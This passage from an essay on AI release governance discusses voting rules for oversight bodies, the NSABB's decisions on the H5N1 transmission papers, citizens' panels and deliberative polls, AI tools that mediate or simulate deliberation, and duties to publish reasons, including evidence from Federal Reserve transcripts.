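A supermajority rule favours whatever happens when the vote fails, so the best rule depends on values. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, requiring four votes to release has the lowest expected loss of the five rules, 0.60 compared with 0.96 for a simple majority. If a wrongful release is only 4 times as bad, requiring four votes to restrict is best, at 0.12 compared with 0.19 for a simple majority. A legislature unwilling to write down an acceptable probability of disaster could express much the same judgment by choosing a voting rule. This would be crude, because the rule stays the same when the evidence is much better or worse than usual.

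Unanimity has a further problem, which Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Suppose all five members must agree before a model is released, and one member's evidence suggests that it is dangerous. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote for release, so she may as well assume that they will. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone saw evidence, four honest votes for "safe" against her own evidence leave only a 7% chance that it is dangerous. If she accepts any risk below 20%, she votes for release. But her colleagues can reason the same way. A unanimous vote is then only weak evidence that the model is safe, and a rule meant to prevent wrongful releases could allow more of them. Members can avoid this by telling each other what they found before they vote, which is another reason to spend time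 on unshared facts.

When members disagree about values, unanimity also gives the most extreme of them a veto. If the five members' thresholds run from 1% to 50%, as in the earlier example, a body that needs unanimity to release a model will release it only when p is below 1%, and a body that needs unanimity to restrict a model will restrict it only when p is above 50%. The member with the veto can use it to bargain for something else, such as a stricter rule on another subject. Blinder and Morgan may have found no difference between majority and unanimity because their students all wanted the same high score and so had no reason to hold out.

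For most release decisions, a simple majority with recorded dissents seems best. A supermajority makes sense for approving actions that are hard to undo, such as allowing a developer to publish a model's weights, where the body would rather wrongly refuse than wrongly approve.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. The papers might help doctors see a pandemic coming, but they might also help someone start one. The manuscripts alarmed White House security staff, and the health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether they should be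 published.

The board consists of scientists, lawyers, public health experts and journal editors. It could only advise, but the government and the journals were waiting for its advice. Its members spent hundreds of hours on the papers. They judged that the research's potential harms were greater than its benefits, as the acting chair explained at the time (Keim (2012), in *The NSABB Recommendations*). In November 2011 they voted unanimously against full publication (Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). In a split vote, they then recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Approved researchers would get the full version privately.

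Four months later, on March 29 and 30, 2012, the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

Several things had changed in between:

- Fouchier's new version made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. He told reporters that the board had misunderstood this, although the information was in the original (Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*).
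- The board saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor outbreaks.
- Intelligence officials gave a classified briefing. Keim said it left many members thinking that full publication would not add much to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences abroad.
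- The government issued a new policy for catching dangerous research earlier. It came out at the end of the meeting's first day, and Keim said it affected his own view, because he had always worried most about the next experiment.
- Nobody had found a way to send the details only to those who needed them. The board member Ken Berns, quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said there was no good international mechanism for it and "no agency was willing to take it on."

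The two sides' written reasons are mostly about facts, although the vote looks like a clash between caution and openness. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority held that the papers were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus spread through the air, as he claimed, and appeared to be as harmful as its parent strain. The majority also expected the data to improve surveillance, but the minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently and that looking for these mutations could distract people from more important ones.

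The board's standard favoured publication unless the information could be directly misused to create a "significant and near-term" risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Members still had to make a value judgement about what counted as significant. The vote doesn't show whether the twelve in the majority thought misuse unlikely, or thought it fairly likely but worth accepting for the sake of international cooperation. Keim told the Senate that these members "were clearly still troubled by this research".

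One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, accused the NIH of arranging the result. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. He complained that the flu experts who spoke did the same kind of research and had a stake in the decision, that no one doing front-line surveillance was there to say whether the data would help, and that the classified briefing was nearly useless. The briefing did not cover careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

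Amy Patterson of the NIH denied all this in a reply that CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarised. She wrote that Osterholm had received a draft of the agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it. Osterholm said the NIH had failed to invite independent experts he recommended, but Patterson said it had received no such suggestions. She also said that officials responsible for surveillance had attended, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough.

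Outsiders can't settle most of this because the meeting was closed, but one complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Officials had judged redaction too difficult, so members had to choose between full publication and none (Maher (2012), in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The board had chosen redaction in November. Members who still preferred it now had to vote for their second choice, and the count of 12 to 6 doesn't show how many did. Removing an option can change the result of a vote even if no member's views have changed. The officials may well have been right that redaction wouldn't work, but the board should still have heard the evidence and voted on whether to accept it.

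I don't think the reversal shows that the board was weak. If its members had believed that the airborne virus killed ferrets, they were right to change their minds when they learned that it didn't. The November vote is more worrying, because a large group of experts agreed unanimously after hundreds of hours of discussion while at least some of them misread a central fact. Condorcet's theorem leaves out this kind of shared error. One conversation with Fouchier, whom they didn't question in person until March, might have corrected it. But he had a strong interest in how they understood his work, and Keim cautioned that a virus that spares ferrets could still be dangerous to people.

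The health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April (Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By then Fouchier had told the board about another mutation that let the virus spread between ferrets, so the board was likely to face the same question again.

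Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, later argued that the board should be replaced (Ehrlich 2014, in *H5N1*). The NIH had organised the meeting, and the head of its infectious-disease institute, which had funded the research, took part in the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget that could call its own meetings, set its own agenda and summon outside experts. An agency that had funded research would have only a limited part in discussing it. An AI oversight body could apply the same rule to any department that promotes the industry or buys its models, and to the developer whose model is under review. They could give evidence and answer questions, but the members would decide who else to hear and which options to vote on.

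## Panels of randomly chosen citizens

Nobody voted on the H5N1 papers as an ordinary member of the public, though the public would have been exposed to any outbreak. Giving ordinary residents a seat or two would help only a little. A citizens' panel is a larger group of residents, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and give recommendations or opinions. Such a panel can't test a classifier, but it could judge how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful restriction. Its judgment might have a better claim to be the public's than that of seven appointees.

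### From the lottery to the vote

Organisers usually begin by writing to thousands of randomly selected households. Often only 2% to 5% of those invited accept, and these volunteers tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than their neighbours. The organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. This step is called stratification.

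Suppose 400 people volunteer for a panel of 100, and graduates are 60% of the volunteers but only 35% of the population. The organisers draw 35 members from the 240 graduates and 65 from the 160 others. Each graduate volunteer has a 15% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate volunteer has a 41% chance. The panel now has the right number of graduates, but quotas can only correct for what organisers measure. If the non-graduates who volunteered are unusually worried about AI, the panel will be too. Britain's national climate assembly added a quota for how concerned people were about climate change, and an AI panel could do the same for concern about AI.

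Members then read a briefing, which works best if people on both sides of the issue have checked it. They split into small groups, work out what they want to ask, and question the experts. Each group has a moderator who gives no opinion and makes sure quiet members speak. At the end, everyone votes or fills in a private questionnaire.

A citizens' assembly meets over several weekends and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented, people answer the same questions before and after a few days of discussion, and the results show how their opinions changed. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes deliberative polls as interactive surveys that give people no chance to build proposals together, a task he considers much harder. An oversight body could use a poll to get a number,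 such as a tolerable frequency of disasters. It would learn more from an assembly about which harms to count, because a questionnaire can only cover options its writers have already thought of.

Polls also need more people. Even with a perfect lottery, a 55% majority on a panel of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the whole public might have favored the other side after the same process. With 500 people, the margin is about 4 points.

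### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place near Dallas over four days in September 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), which reuses the poll's data, counts 526 participants, all registered voters. A research organisation at the University of Chicago recruited them by sampling addresses. They discussed immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same questions.

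Fishkin and three colleagues analysed the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). On many of the most divisive proposals, the party that had been keenest lost much of its enthusiasm:

| Proposal | Supporters' party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to come legally | Republican | 79% | 40% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democratic | 82% | 59% |
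| Give every newborn a government bond | Democratic | 62% | 21% |

The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes, but it can't show which part of the event did. Participants read a briefing, questioned experts, argued in small groups and ate with strangers for four days, and any of these might have mattered most.

Fishkin and his colleagues also reported large falls in hostility between the parties, but the size of the fall depends on the question. Wali and Tayyab looked at five items, such as whether political opponents think clearly and know enough, and found that hostility fell by only 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.07 among Democrats. People can apparently drop a policy fairly easily while still thinking that its opponents are foolish.

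### Why panels often avoid polarization

The discussions in Colorado polarized people, but deliberative polls usually don't. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn studied the small groups in several of these polls and found that groups moved away from the middle of the scale about as often as towards it (*Consensus and Polarization in Small Group Deliberations*, 2007).

Random selection helps because a random group is likely to contain people who disagree. The briefing supplies arguments that nobody in the room would have made, and private questionnaires let people change their minds without announcing it. Moderation seems to help even when the members are like-minded. In *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund had groups of like-minded Finns discuss the status of the Swedish language. Opinions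 became more extreme in groups that talked freely, but not in groups with a moderator and rules for discussion.

Mock juries show that deliberation can push groups toward extreme decisions. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had more than 3,000 jury-eligible residents consider punitive damages in groups of six. The groups usually awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand. In 27% of cases, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had initially proposed. These groups had no moderator, and they had to agree on a number with no obvious upper limit.

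The answer to a question such as "how many times worse is a wrongful release?" also has no upper limit. An AI panel that discussed it until everyone agreed might push the ratio up in the same way, and a rise from 19 to 99 would lower the decision threshold from 5% to 1%. A safer method would be to have members choose privately between a few concrete cases, and to report the spread of answers along with the median.

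### What governments did with the answers

Ireland's constitution had banned almost all abortion since 1983, and politicians were afraid to deal with the subject. In 2016 they referred it to an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. The members met over five weekends, and 87% voted that the ban should not stay as it was. Nearly two-thirds wanted abortion to be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy, which went further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee accepted most of their advice. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

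The Irish assembly on abortion had its clearest effect on politicians, who learned that ordinary people could discuss the subject calmly and that a liberal law might pass. It seems to have done less to persuade the public, since polls had shown majorities for looser rules before it met and most voters probably knew little about its discussions. Holding an assembly also doesn't guarantee that voters will support the changes that follow. In March 2024, they heavily rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later Irish assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording that the assembly recommended.

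France's president, Emmanuel Macron, did not fully keep his promise to pass on proposals from a panel of citizens "without filter". He had asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals in June 2020, and he rejected three almost immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit. The government later claimed to be carrying out about a hundred of the rest in whole or in part, while the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% that had survived unchanged. Both counts can be right, because a law that encourages home renovation can be counted as partly carrying out a proposal to renovate every home. In 2021 the panel's members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

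South Korea's government came much closer to letting a panel decide. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and in 2017 he let a deliberative poll settle whether to finish them. Of the 471 people who completed it, 59.5% voted to resume construction, and he accepted the result even though it went against his own position. The question suited a panel because it had two answers and a deadline, and both sides had experts who could explain the risks.

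### The NICE Citizens Council

Unlike those panels, the Citizens Council worked for a technical regulator, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether Britain's health service should pay for new treatments. NICE estimates how much healthy life a drug adds for the money, and for many years it was reluctant to recommend drugs that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of good health. Economists can estimate that cost, but they can't say whether a year of life is worth more to a child than to a pensioner.

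In 2002 NICE created a council of thirty members of the public to advise on such questions. It advertised for applicants and chose people who together resembled the population, so selection wasn't purely random. Members served for up to three years and met for two or three days at a time to question witnesses and debate. NICE asked them about general principles, never about particular drugs.

| Question | The Council's answer | What NICE did |
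|---|---|---|
| Should age affect who gets treatment? (2003) | Only where age predicts benefit or risk | Adopted this in its guidelines on social value judgments |
| Should NICE spend more to rescue someone in immediate danger of death? (2006) | Yes in exceptional cases, by 21 votes to 6 | Declined to adopt a separate rule |
| Should the severity of an illness count? (2008) | Yes, according to most members | Soon gave extra weight to some treatments at the end of life |

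NICE explained in 2008 that it had refused because money spent on a rescue comes from other patients, who are anonymous and have nobody to argue for them. The Council had not overlooked this serious reason, so the disagreement was about values. Political pressure over cancer drugs probably influenced the end-of-life rule more than the Council did.

Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett observed the early meetings for *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). They found that members at first spent little time debating with one another because presentations and set exercises filled the agenda, though better facilitation helped.

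The Council's last reports date from the mid-2010s, but it is less clear why it ended. It may have ended because a standing council costs money even when the agency has no question ready for it, and because this one had already answered many of the broad questions that NICE kept facing. Since 2021 NICE has instead run NICE Listens, a programme that recruits new members of the public for each topic. An AI regulator could start the same way, but it would not have members who had spent three years learning how the regulator makes decisions.

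### Exercises on AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argued for citizen panels on AI with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Companies have since run larger exercises than most governments. Meta held online "community forums" with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* gives the numbers for these forums and for a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The newest public exercises are a Swiss assembly, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, and a three-month European panel, covered in The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

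| Exercise | Participants | Question | Result | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | how to handle harassment in virtual reality | considered opinions on when the company should step in | advice to Meta |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | over 1,000 each time | chatbots' openness with users, data retention and cultural sensitivity | in 2023, majorities accepted chatbots that use past conversations if users know about it | advice to Meta |
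| Anthropic, 2023 | about 1,000 Americans | what rules a chatbot should follow | a test model trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers in some areas | one principle, on disability rights, added for Claude 3 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | how to govern AI responsibly | 20 proposals on privacy, transparency, human control and other subjects | a report for policymakers |
| European Union, 2026 | about 150 from all 27 countries | how to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic | 23 recommendations | the Commission says they will inform its work |

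Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project produced the most traceable change, but it was hardly a deliberation, because people voted online on short statements, and could add their own, without discussing them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it with some outside experts, and that the public did not take part. She also advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, and complains that OpenAI never built anything to match its reach. She says Meta's forums proved that large-scale deliberation can work, but she wants a permanent institution instead of one-off pilots.

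Most of the questions in these exercises were about how AI should behave towards its users. A company can learn a lot from the answers without giving up any decision it cares about. Asking 1,000 people whether a chatbot should remember their conversations is much less awkward than asking them whether a 5% chance of disaster is low enough to release the chatbot.

Some proposals would give citizens more power. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a social license for transformative AI* suggests a randomly chosen council that picks a few acceptable model constitutions. The US government would then give contracts only to developers that adopt one of them. That would at least let someone other than the president define political neutrality. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global assembly, independent of companies and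 governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They argue that rivals might slow down if each could trust the others to do so, and that evaluators who judge models by the developers' own thresholds can't supply this trust. Randomly chosen citizens would be more neutral about the threshold, but they couldn't verify that a laboratory in another country was respecting it. Members from authoritarian countries also might not feel free to disagree with their governments.

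At the United Nations, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international AI talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments have not yet agreed to use such a channel.

### Who controls the agenda, and who listens

A sponsor can influence a panel's result by choosing the question. Macron fixed the 40% emissions target before the French members arrived, so they could discuss how to reach it but not whether it was right. NICE chose its Council's questions, and Meta chose to ask about harassment and chatbots. If a developer asked a panel which safeguards its new model should have, members might never get to say that they would rather it not be released.

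Organisers can reduce this problem by letting opponents share control. For an AI panel, a developer and one of its critics could each approve the briefing and nominate half of the experts, and panel members could call other experts and add options to the ballot. Someone still has to choose the original question, and it is better for a legislature to do this than the agency or company whose conduct the panel will judge.

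Sponsors can also ignore a panel's recommendations. Requiring sponsors to reply is a more modest remedy than making the recommendations binding, which would give power to people whom nobody elected and nobody can remove. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community must debate the recommendations of its permanent citizens' assemblies and explain any that it rejects. NICE's reply on rescues would have met such a rule, but a promise that recommendations "will inform" a government's work would not.

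### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving panels binding power, even if they are perfectly fair. Supporters say that a panel deserves authority because its members resemble the public and are better informed. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that these two claims conflict. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but after days of evidence and discussion, many have changed their minds, so their opinions on the question no longer match the public's.

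A French driver who opposed the lower speed limit didn't hear the discussion that convinced the members, and she can't vote them out. She also can't assume that it would have convinced her, since some members heard everything and still voted no. If the panel's decision were binding, she would have to defer to it blindly. Lafont thinks democratic citizens owe one another reasons that they can examine and accept for themselves, and a report that 60 out of 100 strangers changed their minds isn't such a reason.

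Defenders can reply that people already accept verdicts from juries they didn't sit on and drug approvals from agencies they don't understand. Mark Warren and Michael MacKenzie suggested, in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democracy* (2012), that busy voters could trust a panel much as they might trust a well-informed friend. But voters can stop following a friend's advice, which they couldn't do if a panel's decision were binding. A panel choosing an acceptable risk of mass death would also differ from a jury, because it would be writing the law rather than applying one that the legislature wrote.

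Lafont's argument is convincing against panels that make binding decisions, but much weaker against those that only advise. She accepts this, and thinks panels can show the public where its opinions might change with more information. Ireland's assembly worked roughly this way, because voters made the final decision. An AI panel could likewise recommend a limit on risk for Congress to adopt or reject. If Congress refuses to set one, appointed commissioners will choose the limit, and the driver would have to defer to them too. In that case, a panel's published reasons would be better than nothing.

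### Cost and speed

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that in-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The French convention cost more than €5 million, over half of what the American AI evaluator receives in a year. It also took about nine months, whereas Commerce banned and restored Fable 5 in eighteen days.

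Meeting online saves some time and money. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that a global assembly on climate and food held 14 three-hour sessions for its 105 members between January 17 and March 14, 2026, in moderated groups arranged by time zone. Davies's *OpenGovHub discussion* lists another option, a body that buys deliberation on AI from existing assemblies. An eight-week process is still too slow for an emergency, and members probably couldn't see classified evidence about a jailbreak.

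A panel should therefore follow NICE's example and answer general questions before any particular model is awaiting a decision. It could decide whether to measure a model's danger against a fixed level of harm or against tools already on the market, and what should happen when tests are inconclusive. After an emergency order, another panel could judge whether officials had stayed within the limits the first panel set.

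A panel could also recommend a threshold above which models should be restricted. Suppose 100 members each choose one privately, and the median is 5%. If the whole public went through the same process, its median could differ because the members were chosen by lottery, but it would probably lie between the answers of the 40th and 60th most cautious members. If those answers are 3% and 8%, an oversight body could release models below 3% and restrict those above 8% with some confidence that the public would agree. Between 3% and 8%, the body's members would have to use their own judgment and defend it.

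### AI that helps people deliberate

Much of a panel's cost comes from moderating discussions and summarising what people said, and AI can do some of this work. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) reports that software roughly halved the time needed to analyse comments in a Cambridge consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people joined an online consultation that used Polis, a tool that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements.

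Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best combined ranking, members criticised it, and the first model revised it. Participants preferred the result to a human mediator's statement 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

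However, members never spoke to one another, and the system looked for statements that people would endorse. People can endorse a vague statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. "Developers should manage serious risks responsibly" would satisfy both a member with a threshold of 1% and one with a threshold of 50%, but an evaluator couldn't use it.

Fulay and colleagues tried to make losing a vote easier to accept. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of work, and participants could then hear recordings from people with different views on policies such as a higher minimum wage. In a randomised experiment with 181 online workers, all of whom saw decisions that went against them, those who used the recordings trusted the process more and rated it as more legitimate, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with the other side. The participants had nothing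 at stake in the decisions. There is also a risk of misuse, because a tool that makes people accept decisions could help someone gain acceptance for bad ones.

### AI that stands in for people

In the newest work, an AI agent argues on each person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans by comparing three ways to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, participants discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed each participant and then took part in the discussion for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed participants and wrote the budget alone.

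| Process | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Taking part in person | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Single AI system | 6.1 |

People mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, and they rated the agents' discussion about as fair as the one they joined themselves, though one participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI system and taking part in person, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. On the direct ratings in the table, the agents closed only about half of the gap.

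The comparison is also biased in the agents' favor, because nobody in the study discussed anything with another person. When asked to imagine doing so, participants split evenly between that and sending an agent. The study measured whether people liked the process, not whether the budgets were good.

Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents that represented invented people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A lobby group would quickly discover how to exploit this. Equal word limits and a random speaking order would remove some of these advantages, but an organiser would also have to give everyone the same model. In earlier tests, agents wrote policy statements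 instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed at the first opportunity every time. This is a bad sign for questions on which people really disagree.

An agent that interviews a real person at least starts from that person's views. It is much cheaper to invent the people too, by telling a language model to answer as, say, a 62-year-old farmer with two children. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 invented Koreans with national surveys on eight policy questions. The simulated answers were off by 29 percentage points on average within demographic groups. The simulation matched the surveys on which of two groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than guessing.

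The simulated discussions had little effect on the agents' opinions, which mostly drifted towards the model's usual opinion. The agents replied to one another politely and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position. But when Jang and colleagues had the same agents write alone, without seeing anyone else's arguments, the groups ended up in nearly the same place in five of the six models tested. Agents built from the survey answers of 498 real people in the Shin-Kori study reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way they changed.

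Wali and Tayyab ran a similar check against America in One Room, with somewhat older models. After reading a balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile to the other party, while the real voters had become slightly less hostile. Three other models' simulated voters also became less hostile, but the change was five to seven times too large, and another model's barely changed. Replacing the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess made GPT-5.1's voters friendlier to the other party.

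An oversight body therefore shouldn't quote a simulated panel as evidence of what the public would accept. A government could get almost any answer by choosing the model, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. Landemore's proposal to have AI companies consult hundreds of millions of their users would at least collect real people's opinions. But users aren't a random sample, and the companies' own models would summarise the users' opinions. She acknowledges both problems, and cites a comparison by The Economist in which the answers of 25 frontier models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries.

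Jang and colleagues suggest giving simulated citizens the smaller job of raising arguments. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled over three rounds, even though the final votes meant little. Organisers could run such a discussion before a real panel meets to find points missing from the briefing.

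## Published reasons, secrecy and review

A citizens' panel can recommend a threshold, but an oversight body still has to decide about each model. Some people will think it decided wrongly, and they can do little about that unless they know the body's reasons.

### What a duty to give reasons does

Members may vote to release a model because they think the danger is tiny or because they think it is worth accepting, and the decision alone doesn't show which. If they have to give reasons, they must state both their estimate of the danger and how they weighed wrongly releasing a model against wrongly restricting one. "The evidence did not justify a restriction" wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out the threshold for a restriction.

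Giving reasons also constrains the body's later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If members release one model at a 5% probability of danger, they have accepted a threshold of at least 5%, which implies that they think a wrongful release is at most 19 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. If they restrict a rival developer's model at 3% a month later, they imply that it is at least 32 times as bad. They may have a good explanation, such as that the rival planned to publish its model's weights, but they have to give it, and the rival can dispute it.

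People accept unfavourable decisions more willingly when officials explain them intelligibly, according to research that Abiri (2026) draws on in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He argues that AI governance needs reasons the public can follow and a credible review process, however well the technology works. But a fluent official can also persuade people to accept a bad decision, so acceptance doesn't show that a decision was right. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, put more weight on people's ability to contest decisions. In their view, this requires groups that can organise, power divided between institutions, and information from independent sources. A body's published reasons add little independent information, since the body wrote them.

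Giving reasons can make agreement harder. Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, and that leaving the second question unsettled lets them live together. One member might restrict a model because she fears a pandemic, and another because he distrusts the developer's security. Forcing them to sign one theory of acceptable risk could break up a majority that agrees on the decision. A body can avoid this by letting each member publish her own reasons, though this gives the next developer somewhat less clear guidance.

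### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decide which new treatments to cover, when people share no principle that would settle who gets what. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they proposed four further conditions for a fair decision. These conditions later influenced NICE, the British health body that ran the Citizens Council.

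The first condition is publicity, meaning anyone can read the decision and the reasons for it. For a decision on a model's release, the published reasons would include the estimated danger, the harms that members counted, the baseline, the ratio between the two errors, and the alternatives they rejected. Commerce's letters about Fable 5 failed this condition because they were private.

A reason is relevant if fair-minded people would accept that it bears on the question, even if they would weigh it differently. "This model helps novices attack hospitals" and "withholding it takes a tool away from defenders" are both relevant reasons, but the chief executive's rudeness about the president is not. Lutnick's public remark about strengthening American leadership in AI is a harder case, because an American voter may find it relevant while the hospital in Toronto has little reason to.

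Under the revision condition, people can challenge a decision, and the body must reconsider it when new evidence arrives. Anthropic got its revision by negotiating. A formal procedure would also have to be open to people who think a release was a mistake, though they are less likely than developers to use it.

Enforcement means that someone ensures the body meets the other three conditions. This could be a court, an inspector general, or a legislative committee whose staff understand the tests.

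The relevance condition matters most and is also the easiest to criticise. A member with a 1% threshold and a colleague with a 20% threshold can both offer relevant reasons, and the condition gives no way to choose between them. Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure because they expected people to go on disagreeing about principles. Their conditions can't determine the threshold, but they can exclude bad reasons and, as decisions accumulate, build up something like case law.

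### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

An oversight body can publish the reasons for a decision without publishing the discussion behind it. Publishing the discussion may change what people say in it. Researchers can study this effect at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and soon the new ones too, five years after each meeting. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

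Greenspan had warned Congress that members couldn't float "half-thought-through" ideas if the public would see them. Meade and Stasavage (2004) tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. For meetings from 1989 to 1997, they recorded whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed at the start of the policy discussion, before the vote. Members disagreed aloud less often after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts. Their formal votes had always been public and didn't change, which is what one would expect if publicity caused the drop in spoken disagreement. Meade and Stasavage concluded that openness may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

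Members did not often disagree in either period. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported that voting members objected to Greenspan's proposed rate 28% of the time, but a later correction lowered this to 11.8%. Members without a vote that year objected 19.3% of the time. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, so the voting record made the committee look more united than it was.

Average behaviour may have changed after 1993 for reasons other than publicity, because the economy and the committee's membership were changing too. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) therefore compared members with one another at the same meetings. They reasoned that newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, so publicity should affect them most. They followed the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, and used software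 to sort what they said into 40 topics. Each figure below shows how much a newcomer's behaviour changed relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before the 1993 change.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | up 48% | up 78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | down 34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | down 52% |
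| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | up 3.5% |

Members prepare for the first discussion over several weeks, and newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to it. In the second discussion, where everyone has to react to the chairman, newcomers made fewer and longer speeches and stayed closer to what others were saying. Publicity seems to have made newcomers more diligent but also more timid.

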